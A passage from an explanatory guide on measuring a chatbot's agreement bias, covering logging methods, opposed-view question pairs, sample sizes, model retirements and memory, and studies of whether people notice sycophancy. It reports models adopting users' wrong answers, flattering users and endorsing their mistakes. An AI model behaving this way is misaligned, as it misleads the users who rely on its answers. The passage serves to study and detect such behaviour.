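| Model | Answer format | Switched when its own answer was right | Switched when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Direct | 5% | 13% |
| o3-mini | With reasoning | 1% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct | 8% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With reasoning | 17% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 51% | 73% |
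| Llama 3.1 8B | With reasoning | 25% | 35% |

All six models switched more often when their own answer was wrong, in both formats. When the suggestion came from "a Stanford professor", the pattern held in eleven of twelve comparisons, all except GPT-3.5 with reasoning. The researchers suggest that models are easier to sway when they lack confidence, which fits Guo and colleagues' results for the much newer GPT-5.4.

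The rates don't translate directly into s, because the suggested option was always wrong, even when the model's own answer was also wrong. In a log of yes-or-no questions, a user who disagrees with a mistaken chatbot must be right, and a chatbot might adopt a correct view more readily than a wrong one. All six models are also old. But the pattern appears across models with very different overall rates, so a user should expect s to depend somewhat on difficulty.

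A single s is then an average whose value depends on the weights. Suppose the chatbot in the two-group example copies the user on 10% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. The average over all questions is 20%. Mantel–Haenszel weighting gives 25%, because it counts the hard group more heavily, and the combined table gives 33%. The user can report the two groups separately, but showing that their rates differ would take about 814 checked answers.

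### A changing mix of questions

A user who starts with simple questions may ask harder ones as they come to rely on the chatbot, which can make it look increasingly sycophantic. In the first version of the two-group example, where the bias is 20% in both groups, a user who moved from easy questions to hard ones would see the false agreement rate rise from 24% to 40%, even though the chatbot was copying just as often as before.

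If the bias depends on question difficulty, an estimate from an old log can be wrong for current use. Suppose 180 of a log's 200 checked answers concern easy questions and 20 concern hard ones, but the user now asks equal numbers of both. If the copying rate is 10% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, the average bias is 12% in the log but 20% for current questions.

Estimating s in each group and weighting the results by the current mix, here half and half, removes the distortion from difficulty. Weighting the individual entries and then applying the formula to the combined table would bring the distortion back and, in this case, give the 33% calculated above.

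Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 20 hard entries now determine half of the result. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

To restore the balance, each easy entry gets a weight of 0.56 and each hard entry a weight of 5. This reduces the effective sample size to 72, almost two thirds less than the number of entries in the log. With 150 easy and 50 hard entries, the effective sample size would be 150. This measure treats all entries as equally informative, so it is only a rough guide for s, which depends mostly on the number of wrong views. Weighting can't correct for kinds of questions that are missing from the log.

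### How long a model lasts

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT on 14 October, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that copies the company's announcements. The model was therefore available in the app for just under 25 weeks.

At the rate assumed earlier, 1.35 outcomes a week, the questions a user asked GPT-5.5 in that time would eventually give about 34. With that many, the user would detect a bias of 20% only about a quarter of the time. If outcomes took 26 weeks to arrive on average, only about 12 would have arrived by the day the model left ChatGPT, and the other 22 would come later. Even with no delay, the user would have needed more than five outcomes a week to collect 134 before the model left.

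Free users had less time with their default model, about 13 weeks, or 18 outcomes. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in early May. OpenAI moved free users to GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August, according to its announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

Like GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol is due to be retired after about 24 weeks. It reached ChatGPT's paid plans on 9 July and is due to leave on 23 December. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it will generally retire models that are "two generations back".

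A user can keep the version fixed for longer by using the API. OpenAI offers dated copies of its models there, called snapshots, and usually gives six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). The GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 70 weeks. A user would collect about 95 outcomes in that time, still fewer than 134. Results from the API may also not apply to the app, as Klem and Peters found.

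### Changes under the same name

The model's name doesn't always identify the version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May that changed the style and quality of its replies but not its name. On 6 August, the company changed GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats. The revised model should offer corrections when simply agreeing would not be useful, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Improves GPT-5.6 Sol And Gives Free Users Unlimited GPT-5.6 Luna*. If the update worked as intended, it may have lowered s. 9to5Mac reported that GPT-5.6 Sol stayed the same in ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's tools for longer tasks and programming, so for a time the same name covered two versions.

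The chatbot's behaviour can also depend on the user's plan. On 29 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ordinary chats to reduce overly flattering language. According to Releasebot, the change applied to people on the Free and Go plans and to those who hadn't signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans, it applied only to the model that takes over when a user reaches the message limit. A Plus or Pro user could therefore get the older behaviour before reaching the limit and the revised behaviour later the same day.

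Some changes are too brief to detect from a log. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and announced on 29 April that it had reverted the update because the model's replies were overly agreeable. In those four days, the user in the example would have asked roughly one question that later produced an outcome.

Each entry should therefore also include the plan, the part of the app and the reasoning setting, since the August update gave Plus and Pro users a slider for how much reasoning ChatGPT uses for a reply. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, reasoning made five of the six models less likely to adopt the user's wrong option but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet about twice as likely to do so. The user should ask each logged question in a new chat, because an old one may continue on a different model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, for example, it moved existing conversations to newer models,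 and it warns that replies in older chats may differ as a result.

Improvements over time can create a small false bias even if no version of the chatbot is sycophantic. Suppose that during the log the user's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and the chatbot's from 80% to 90%. More of the user's mistakes then come from the period when the chatbot was also less accurate, and the formula gives a bias of about 2%. Treating each version as a separate group removes this false bias but, as usual with smaller groups, makes the estimate less precise.

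### Discounting old entries

A user who starts a new log with every version may never have a large enough log, but combining all versions may produce an estimate that describes models that no longer exist. A compromise is to reduce the weight of old entries gradually. For example, the newest checked answer can count as 1, with each earlier answer counting 0.98 times as much as the one after it. An answer then counts half as much once 34 newer ones have arrived, which takes about 25 weeks at 1.35 checked answers a week.

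This limits how much the log can ever reveal. If λ is the weight per step, the effective sample size of an endless log is

(1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

With a weight of 0.98, the effective sample can't exceed 1.98/0.02, or 99. The 95% interval for a bias of 20% is then never narrower than about ±18 points, and the power to detect the bias never exceeds about 57%. To reach an effective sample of 172, the user would need a weight of about 0.988. An answer would then take 44 weeks to lose half its weight, much longer than GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT.

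Discounting also makes the estimate slow to respond. Suppose a new version of the chatbot raises the true bias from 10% to 30%. After 34 more checked answers, the discounted estimate would have reached only about 20%. If the user had started again instead, the estimate would be 30% on average, but it would be based on only 34 answers. Taking both the lag and chance into account, the discounted estimate would typically be about 14 points off and the restarted one about 17. Discounting would have a clearer advantage if the change were smaller, while starting again would be better with more new answers.

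A gradual discount suits gradual change, but when a company announces a new model, the user can cut the weight of all earlier entries at once, for example by half. They should choose the rule before looking at the new results, because otherwise they could keep the old entries only when those support what they already suspect. The user will seldom have enough entries to tell whether the new model's bias differs from the old one's, because distinguishing a bias of 20% from one of 10% takes about 1,289 checked answers from each version, as calculated earlier.

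### Memory and growing context

The information a chatbot receives about the user may grow even if the model never changes. GPT-5.5 Instant could use past chats, files and Gmail more effectively than its predecessor, though according to MacRumors this was initially limited to paid subscribers. An answer in the sixth month of a log may therefore depend on five months of history that didn't exist when the log began.

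In their experiment on personal advice, Jain and colleagues tested the short memory profiles described earlier, each student's full two weeks of conversations, and a set of unrelated conversations of the same length as context. The unrelated conversations consisted of factual questions and writing tasks that revealed nothing about the student.

For three of the models, memory profiles increased sycophancy much more than full conversations did. The changes below are relative to replies without context.

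| Model | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

A profile contains less information than the conversations it comes from, so the amount of personal detail can't explain the difference. Jain and colleagues gave the models the profile and told them to personalise their replies, and suggest this instruction may have mattered more than the context. If so, turning memory on could change s immediately, not just as the profile grows.

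Unrelated conversations also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The evidence for Llama 4 Scout is weaker than for the other models because long contexts often made it produce nonsense, so the researchers excluded 55% of the unrelated conversations and 38% of the students' own.

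These figures can't be used to correct a log, because they concern personal advice and include no equivalent of A_R. Jain and colleagues compared replies with and without the history but did not measure how agreement changed from day to day. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies, and its verdict matched the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of a sample of 300. GPT-5.1 was the newest of the five models tested, so newer models may respond less to memory.

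The user can keep the context constant by turning memory off and asking each logged question in a new chat. The estimate then applies to chats without memory, which may not be how they normally use the chatbot. To measure the bias in everyday use, they can leave memory on and record the setting in each entry, but the bias may change as the profile grows. Entries with memory on and off belong in separate groups.

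## Asking the same question with opposite stated views

A user can measure a chatbot's deference without knowing the right answer by using an opposed-view pair, which means asking the same question in two fresh chats and claiming to believe opposite answers. The user gets the result that day instead of waiting for an outcome that may never arrive. Using the same question also avoids comparing questions the user got right with ones they got wrong, which may be harder.

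### Running a pair

For the boiler question, a pair has five steps:

1. Write a question with exactly two possible answers and a sentence for each view, here "I think it stays valid" and "I think it lapses". Give no reasons for either.
2. Toss a coin to decide which view to state first.
3. Turn memory off, open a new chat and ask the question with the first view.
4. On the same day, open another new chat with the same model and settings, and ask the question with the other view.
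5. Record whether the chatbot agreed in each chat.

With memory on, the second answer could depend on the first chat. The coin toss decides which opinion the user states first, because if they always started with their real one, a change in the service between the two chats could look like deference.

In the copying model, suppose the chatbot's own answer would be "it lapses" with probability a. It then agrees with the two views at these rates:

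agreement with "it lapses" = s + (1 − s)a

agreement with "it stays valid" = s + (1 − s)(1 − a)

The two agreement rates add up to 1 + s, whatever the value of a. If the bias is 20% and the chatbot would answer "it lapses" 95% of the time, the rates are 96% and 24%. On a harder question, where it would give that answer only 60% of the time, they are 68% and 52%, which also add up to 120%. The question's difficulty cancels because both rates come from the same question. In a log, the two rates come from different sets of questions, which may differ in difficulty. Even with pairs, if the chatbot copies more on hard questions, the result is an average for the questions the user chose.

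To estimate s, the user counts the pairs in which the chatbot agreed with both views, subtracts the number in which it agreed with neither, and divides by the total number of pairs. If it agreed with both views in 14 of 62 pairs and with neither in 2, the estimate is 12/62, or 19%.

### How many pairs are enough

If the chatbot's own answer never varies, it always agrees with a user who states that answer, and agrees with a user who states the opposite view only when it copies the user. Each pair of chats is then one yes-or-no observation of copying, with probability s and variance s(1 − s). For a bias of 20%, an interval of ±10 points requires 3.84 × 0.16/0.01, or about 62 pairs. A user could finish those 124 chats in a few evenings. The same precision takes about 337 checked answers, or nearly five years at the rate assumed earlier. To detect the bias with 80% power, the user needs about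 39 pairs.

Real chatbots sometimes answer the same question differently in two chats, which adds chance variation to every pair. The user can measure this by asking some of the questions twice without stating a view. If the two answers differ in a share d of cases, the variance per pair is

s(1 − s) + (1 − s)²d

| Repeated neutral questions with different answers (d) | Pairs needed for ±10 points |
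|---|---|
| 0% | 62 |
| 10% | 87 |
| 20% | 111 |
| 50% | 185 |

Even a chatbot that guessed at random on every question would require fewer pairs than checked answers.

Asking a question several times with each stated view also shows how often the chatbot adopts the user's view on that question. Gupta and colleagues took 20 answers to each version of a question because recording only the most likely answer would make a model that adopts the user's view in a fifth of its replies appear never to do so. For estimating the average bias, though, new questions are a better use of the user's time. If the chatbot always adopts the user's view on some questions and never on others, repeating the same ones adds almost no information.

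Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on pairs of opposite views about 25 topics, presenting each view 20 times. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite view about as often, so it apparently preferred books rather than being sycophantic. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed with both views, 93% of the time on average, which corresponds to an s of about 86%. But on basic facts such as the shape of the Earth, it agreed with the false view less than 6% of the time. A user who tests only matters of taste could therefore greatly overestimate the bias on factual questions.

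### A stated view against no view

More simply, a user can ask the question once without stating a view and once with their real opinion. This feels more natural because the user never has to claim something they don't believe. But it provides less information per question, because when the neutral answer already matches the user's view, the chatbot can't change its answer by copying that view.

In the worked example, the chatbot would agree with the user on 64% of questions without hearing their view and on 71% after hearing it. The rise is 7 points because copying the user can increase agreement only on the other 36% of questions. Dividing the rise by 36% gives the bias, s, of 20%. Even if the chatbot's own answers never vary, measuring s to within 10 points by this before-and-after comparison takes about 171 questions, compared with 62 pairs when each question is asked with opposite stated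 views.

McNemar's test is the standard way to analyse such before-and-after answers. It uses only the answers that changed. Let b be the number that moved to the user's view and c the number that moved away from it. Random variation should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the user calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and reports an effect at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. Suppose that of 171 answers, 16 moved towards the user's view, 5 moved away and 150 stayed the same. The result is 121/21, or 5.8. For counts this small, an exact binomial calculation is safer, and here it gives a p-value of 2.7%. If the chatbot disagreed with the user in 62 of the neutral chats, the estimate of s is 11/62, or 18%.

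The user should choose which view to state before seeing the chatbot's neutral answer. Always claiming the opposite of that answer gives the chatbot a chance to switch on every question, but it can also make random variation look like agreement bias. If neutral answers differ between two chats 18% of the time, an unbiased chatbot would seem to give way on 18% of questions. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions that a model still answered correctly after they swapped the order of the options.

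Their rate can also differ from s because they counted a question as flipped if at least one of the wrong opinions they stated changed the model's answer. If a model had an independent 10% chance of adopting each of three wrong opinions, this rule would give a rate of 27%. Their figure of 33% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore not the chance that a user stating one wrong opinion would change its answer.

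### Disputes with the sides exchanged

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, applied the paired design to arguments between two people. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to wash the dishes. Every prompt included both people's full accounts, and only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. With two label assignments and two orders for each dispute, there were 240 prompts, and the model had to answer each with "You" or "Them".

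They read the probabilities the models gave to the two words instead of counting answers, and expressed the difference in logits, which are log odds. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, support for a person's position was 16.1 logits higher when that person was the user. In GPT-4.1, the difference was 9.3 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. The experiment covers only two models, both well behind today's best, and an app user sees the answer but not the probabilities.

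Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, whereas GPT-4.1 favoured the user in most and the other person in a minority. The averages don't show this difference. Christian and Mazor argue that a bias towards one user doesn't make up for a bias against another. Someone who runs pairs should therefore report the double agreements and double disagreements separately. A chatbot with ten of each in 62 pairs would have an s of zero, and so would a very different chatbot with none of either.

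When the models were asked not to be sycophantic, Qwen remained strongly biased towards the user, and GPT-4.1 became biased against the user by 5.9 logits. If a user has such an instruction in their settings, it should be active in both chats, and the result then applies only to chats that include it.

Christian and Mazor also had each model judge the disputes with the neutral labels "Person D" and "Person Q". A user can do the same by describing a quarrel in the third person, giving both accounts without revealing which person they are. They can then compare the verdict with the one they get when they describe the quarrel in the first person, although their summary of the other side may be unfair both times.

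### How wording changes the result

The way a user states a view can change the size and even the direction of the measured bias. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Scout, on 500 prompts from each of three collections: moral conflicts, comparisons of two written answers, and debate questions. They added a remark to each prompt, pushing the model towards one answer or away from it. The remarks were statements, questions and commands, and ranged in certainty from "maybe it's A" to "it's certainly A". Each had a matching negative, such as "maybe it's not A".

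Their score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more often the model gave an answer when pushed towards it than when pushed away:

S = log₁₀[P(answer, pushed towards) / P(answer, pushed away)]

In the copying model, the difference between these two probabilities is the bias, s, but their ratio also depends on how often the model would give the answer anyway. When s is 20%, S is 0.18 for an answer the model would otherwise give half the time and 0.54 for one it would give a tenth of the time. The scores are therefore best for comparing wordings on the same questions. For a user who asks each question with both stated views, the difference is the better measure.

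S was positive in most tests and generally rose with the certainty of the remark. Commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the strongest effect. When Llama compared written answers, S rose from 0.28 for the mildest command to 1.83 for the strongest, while remarks phrased as questions had almost no effect. A model may read such a command as an instruction rather than an opinion, so this result is weaker evidence of ordinary deference. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move away from the user's suggestion, especially when the user sounded certain.

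Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found that chatbots can agree less when the user sounds sure. The October version of the study covers 106 models, up from 45 in July. Parikh asked each model yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The study tested both options of every decision and asked each question four times. Questions worded like "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than those worded like "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 of the 106 models, by an average of 27 points.

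Certainty alone can't explain this, because a plain statement of commitment ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement by 24 points on average. Even the models that resisted "right?" agreed more after this statement. Parikh concludes that the newer models react to the form of the request rather than the preference behind it. This may also explain much of the apparent conflict with *SWAY*, whose strongest effects came from statements and commands. But the studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation is untested.

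Parikh tested both options, so we can apply the pair formula to the average results. This table shows the resulting value of s for each wording.

| Form of the question | Neutral question | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | −4% | −18% | +36% |
| Luna or Willow: is Luna the better choice? | −38% | −42% | +18% |
| Should I go with Luna? | +42% | +8% | +50% |

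The neutral column is not zero, even though the user has stated no preference, because the two options are not exact opposites. A chatbot can reasonably say yes to both "Should I go with Luna?" and "Should I go with Willow?", or decline to rank them, which counts as a no here. The same problem affects "maybe?", because either name might be the better one. In a valid pair, one view must be true and the other false, as with a warranty that either lapses or doesn't.

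The table also shows that when a stated view is compared with none, the result depends on how the neutral question is worded. Compared with Parikh's three neutral wordings, "right?" lowered agreement by 7, 1 or 17 points. Comparing two opposite stated views avoids this problem because it doesn't need a neutral question.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect how often a model agrees. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction to reply with only the letter of an answer from the user's objection to the original question. One small model then gave way 19 points more often and another 8 points less often. *When Truth Is Overridden* reports that models agreed less when the prompt attributed a belief to someone else than when the user claimed it. A user should keep the wording identical within each pair, apart from the answer claimed, and use phrases from their own past chats. Varying the phrases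 across pairs makes the average depend less on any one of them.

### What the pairs leave out

A pair shows that the chatbot's answer depends on the stated view, but it doesn't show whether the answer got worse as a result. If the user is often right where the chatbot is unsure, some deference may be warranted. Pairs also give equal weight to a view the user holds and one they would never hold. If the chatbot resists absurd claims but accepts plausible ones, including absurd claims in the pairs will produce an estimate of s that is too low for normal use.

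Staged questions may also differ from natural ones. In a real chat, the user might describe the boiler, mention what a neighbour said and ask about the warranty in the fourth message. A short question with a bare opinion and a request for yes or no looks more like a test, and Parikh notes that a recent model might treat it as one. Klem and Peters found large differences between the API and the app, so the user should run the pairs in the app they normally use. To check whether the short questions are realistic enough, the user can take a few old messages in full, change only the stated view and compare the results.

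Users can also reveal their views without stating them. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes an early experiment by Perez and colleagues in which models received a short biography of the user and then a political question. The biography gave no opinion on that question, but the models tended to support gun control when the user was a Democrat. A job title, a loaded word or the choice of facts could have a similar effect. Both chats in an opposed-view pair contain the same clues, so the clues' influence cancels out, as does the question's difficulty. A chatbot could therefore have an s of zero in the pairs and still adapt its answers to what it infers about the user.

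### Adding questions with known answers

To find out what deference costs, the user can combine the pairs with a small number of questions whose answers they know. Let u be the share of the user's views that are right. In the copying model, the chatbot's accuracy after hearing the user's view is su + (1 − s)q, so the accuracy lost to copying is

s × (q − u)

In the worked example, this is 0.20 × (0.85 − 0.70), or 3 percentage points. The user estimates s from the pairs, and q and u from a set of checked questions asked without stating a view.

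With 62 pairs and 50 checked questions, the 95% interval for the loss would run from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. A user who directly compared the chatbot's accuracy with and without the stated view would need about 217 checked questions for the same precision. The reduction from 217 to 50 depends on the assumption that the chatbot copies the stated view equally often whether its own answer is right or wrong.

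The user can test that assumption by asking questions with known answers twice, once without stating a view and once stating a wrong one. In the worked example, accuracy should fall 17 points, from 85% to 68%, and about 55 questions would measure that fall to within 10 points. A much smaller fall would suggest that the chatbot defers mainly on questions it would have answered wrongly anyway, so its deference does less harm than s implies.

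Risk analysts similarly use known-answer questions to judge human experts. In Roger Cooke's classical model, which analysts have applied to nuclear safety and volcanoes, experts estimate the quantities of interest and others whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert typically gives three values that they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. The analyst checks whether the true values fall within the resulting ranges as often as they should, and also rewards narrower ranges. Experts with better scores get more weight in the combined estimate, and those who do badly may get none.

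Cooke's method often uses only about ten such questions. Ten would be too few here, because a yes-or-no answer contains less information than a range, and the interval for the fall in accuracy would be about ±23 points. Cooke's questions test how well experts know their subject and judge their own uncertainty. The user wants to know how much a stated view changes the chatbot's answer, so each question needs at least two chats.

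Both methods assume that performance on the known questions predicts performance on the others. Questions that test an expert should therefore come from the expert's field, and questions that test a chatbot should resemble what the user normally asks. Capital cities would be a poor choice, because the chatbot is probably too sure of them to agree with a wrong answer. Settled entries from the user's log are better, especially ones the user was unsure about. The user should leave out any whose answers the chatbot could now look up online.

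## What people learn without keeping a record

Most users do not keep a log or ask questions in pairs that state opposite views, but they still form an impression of their chatbot from the answers they remember. Experiments on how people learn to trust advisers suggest that people can recognize very bad advice from such impressions when they learn the outcomes promptly. These impressions are much less reliable for detecting agreement bias, partly because a chatbot that agrees more often can also seem more accurate.

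### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how people learn whether an adviser is reliable. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. In the fourth, it was either GPT-5 or another participant.

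The researchers told each adviser model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants then adopted the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right | Right half the time | Never right |
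|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The rates in Experiment 3 are lower because the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, whereas in Experiments 1 and 2 it was one they were unsure of. Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers chose at random which participants would learn the correct answers.

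Without feedback, an AI adviser that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 was not statistically significant. Feedback helped, but in Experiment 1, 61% of participants still accepted an adviser's fifth answer after seeing it get the first four wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

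Trust in the AI advisers was high from the start. In Experiment 4, they persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with them in the first conversation, and a perfect record raised that share only slightly. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in an AI after seeing it fail, rather than gaining trust as it succeeds. Someone who never learns the outcomes may therefore keep trusting a chatbot as much as they did at first.

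Participants noticed more than their choices suggest. In Experiment 1, they used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how often the adviser had been wrong. The three groups' average ratings were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6, in the same order as the advisers' actual error rates. But participants couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. When it was never right, they rated honest error and deliberate deception almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9, although it was following instructions to mislead them. Similarly, a user who realises that a chatbot is often wrong still can't tell sycophancy from ordinary error.

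Participants could also reject a false claim without becoming warier of the adviser. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the AI persuaded participants who got no feedback and disagreed with it 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. Yet the never-right adviser was no less persuasive in the fifth conversation. People may need outside confirmation before they conclude that the adviser is unreliable, and not just one of its answers.

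Flattery may make this harder. An AI adviser's odds of winning over a participant were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered them in its first message, after adjusting for what the participant had written. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

### Why four outcomes were enough

The advisers in these experiments differed in accuracy by 50 or 100 percentage points. A single mistake shows that an adviser isn't always right, and an adviser that is right half the time has only a 6% chance of being wrong four times in a row. In the worked example, the bias lowers the chatbot's accuracy by just 3 percentage points.

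After four verified outcomes, 67% of people using the biased chatbot would have seen no false agreements, compared with 83% of people using an unbiased one. In Wald's ratio test, four verified outcomes would typically raise the score from 1 to about 1.1, well below the user's threshold of 20.

None of the advisers had an agreement bias, either. Each participant had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly, and every adviser agreed with the participant on two of the four. The adviser that was always right agreed with both correct answers and neither incorrect one, so A_R was 100% and A_W was 0%. For the adviser that was never right, A_R was 0% and A_W was 100%. The two rates added up to 100% in every group, so s was zero. Jones and colleagues therefore measured how people learn about accuracy, and their results can't show whether people would notice an adviser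 that copied their answers.

The study's conditions were also unusually good for learning. Participants who got feedback saw an authoritative answer right after each conversation, while a user asking about a boiler might wait eleven weeks for a letter that is open to interpretation. But participants earned nothing for being right, and people may pay closer attention when their own money is at stake.

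### Learning what a signal means

People can learn subtler things about an AI if they get more practice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people could learn how to interpret an AI's stated confidence. In each of 50 trials, participants watched moving dots for a second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour was more common and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

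The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed in each. This table shows how often participants judged it correctly.

| The AI's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: high when right, low when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted upwards | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted downwards | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: low when right, high when wrong | 42% | 69% |

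Participants in the first three groups learned quickly. When confidence was reversed, 44% of participants had still not learned the rule, meaning that they were correct in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% had not learned it.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If the AI reports a confidence of c, the participant believes that its chance of being right is v, where

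ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to its confidence. After each trial, the participant adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference between v and the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model matched 75% of participants' judgements. It also suggests that participants started out too trusting, treating an AI that reported 50% confidence as about 65% accurate. In the reversed group, those who failed to learn the rule hardly changed w when the AI was wrong.

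A chatbot user would have to learn how much the bias reduces the reliability of the chatbot's agreement. In the worked example, the chatbot is right 71% of the time when it disagrees with the user, with or without the bias. When it agrees, as calculated earlier, it is right 87% of the time with the bias and 93% without it.

This is much harder than the task in the experiment, where someone who knew the rule could judge 97% of the AI's answers correctly. Telling 87% from 93% takes about 150 checked agreements, three times the total number of trials in the experiment, and the user would have to know to expect 93%. The user also has little incentive to learn the difference, because the best guess is that the chatbot is right whether it agrees or disagrees, and a user who follows that guess would act the same way in both cases.

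Li and Steyvers caution that learning would probably be harder if outcomes arrived late or not at all. Their participants also had no opinion for the AI to agree with, so the experiment shows that people can learn to discount a signal, but not that they would discount agreement.

### Correcting the wrong thing

When an outcome arrives late, the user has to work out which earlier decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using a naval battle game. Their 26 participants each played six games, dividing five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. They made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with one AI adviser for defence and another for attack. They saw their final score at the end.

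Neither adviser's strategy was the best available. The timing of the defence mattered most. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending out defenders all at once, but players did better when they sent them out late and gradually. The timing of the attack made less difference. Players changed their strategy much more after a bad game than after a good one. After a bad game, they often kept the same defence and delayed their attack. In effect, they departed from the attack adviser's recommendations, although the defence adviser's were probably hurting their results more.

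The study is small, and Parakh and Feigh inferred what players blamed from what the players changed. Players could see running scores during the game, so the feedback was only partly delayed. Even so, they had only seven decisions to think back over, all from the last few minutes.

A chatbot user may have to remember a conversation from months earlier. When a manufacturer refuses to repair a boiler that the chatbot said was under warranty, the user might decide that the chatbot is bad at warranties and stop asking it about them. But if the chatbot was wrong because it copied the user's stated view, it could make the same mistake on a question about tax or train tickets. Without the original wording, the user may not even remember having stated a view.

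### When users notice no difference

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people notice sycophancy while they work. In the study, 24 students each tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots were built on GPT-4.1, a model that is now dated. One tended to endorse the student's mistaken ideas, and the other tended to correct them. When a student's question contained no mistake, the two were about equally accurate.

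The students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one with the corrective chatbot, and 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. When interviewers asked whether the chatbots had differed, 12 students said they had noticed no difference, 5 mentioned things like tone or formatting, and only 7 described anything resembling sycophancy. With so few participants, the 95% interval for the share who would notice sycophancy runs from 15% to 49%.

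The students could test their programs as they worked, so lack of feedback can't fully explain this. They also reported more improvement with the corrective chatbot, which suggests they had some sense of the results. But several attributed any difference to their own questions. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any.

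Knowing about sycophancy was apparently not enough for the students to recognise it. Twelve described chatbots in everyday life that gave inconsistent answers in order to agree with them. Neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of machine learning predicted who noticed the difference in the experiment.

The students spent only 10 to 15 minutes on each program, and nobody had told them that the chatbots might differ. Someone who already suspects sycophancy might do better. But Bo and colleagues had made the two chatbots very different, and the students used them one after the other. Most users have only one chatbot and nothing to compare it with.

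### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

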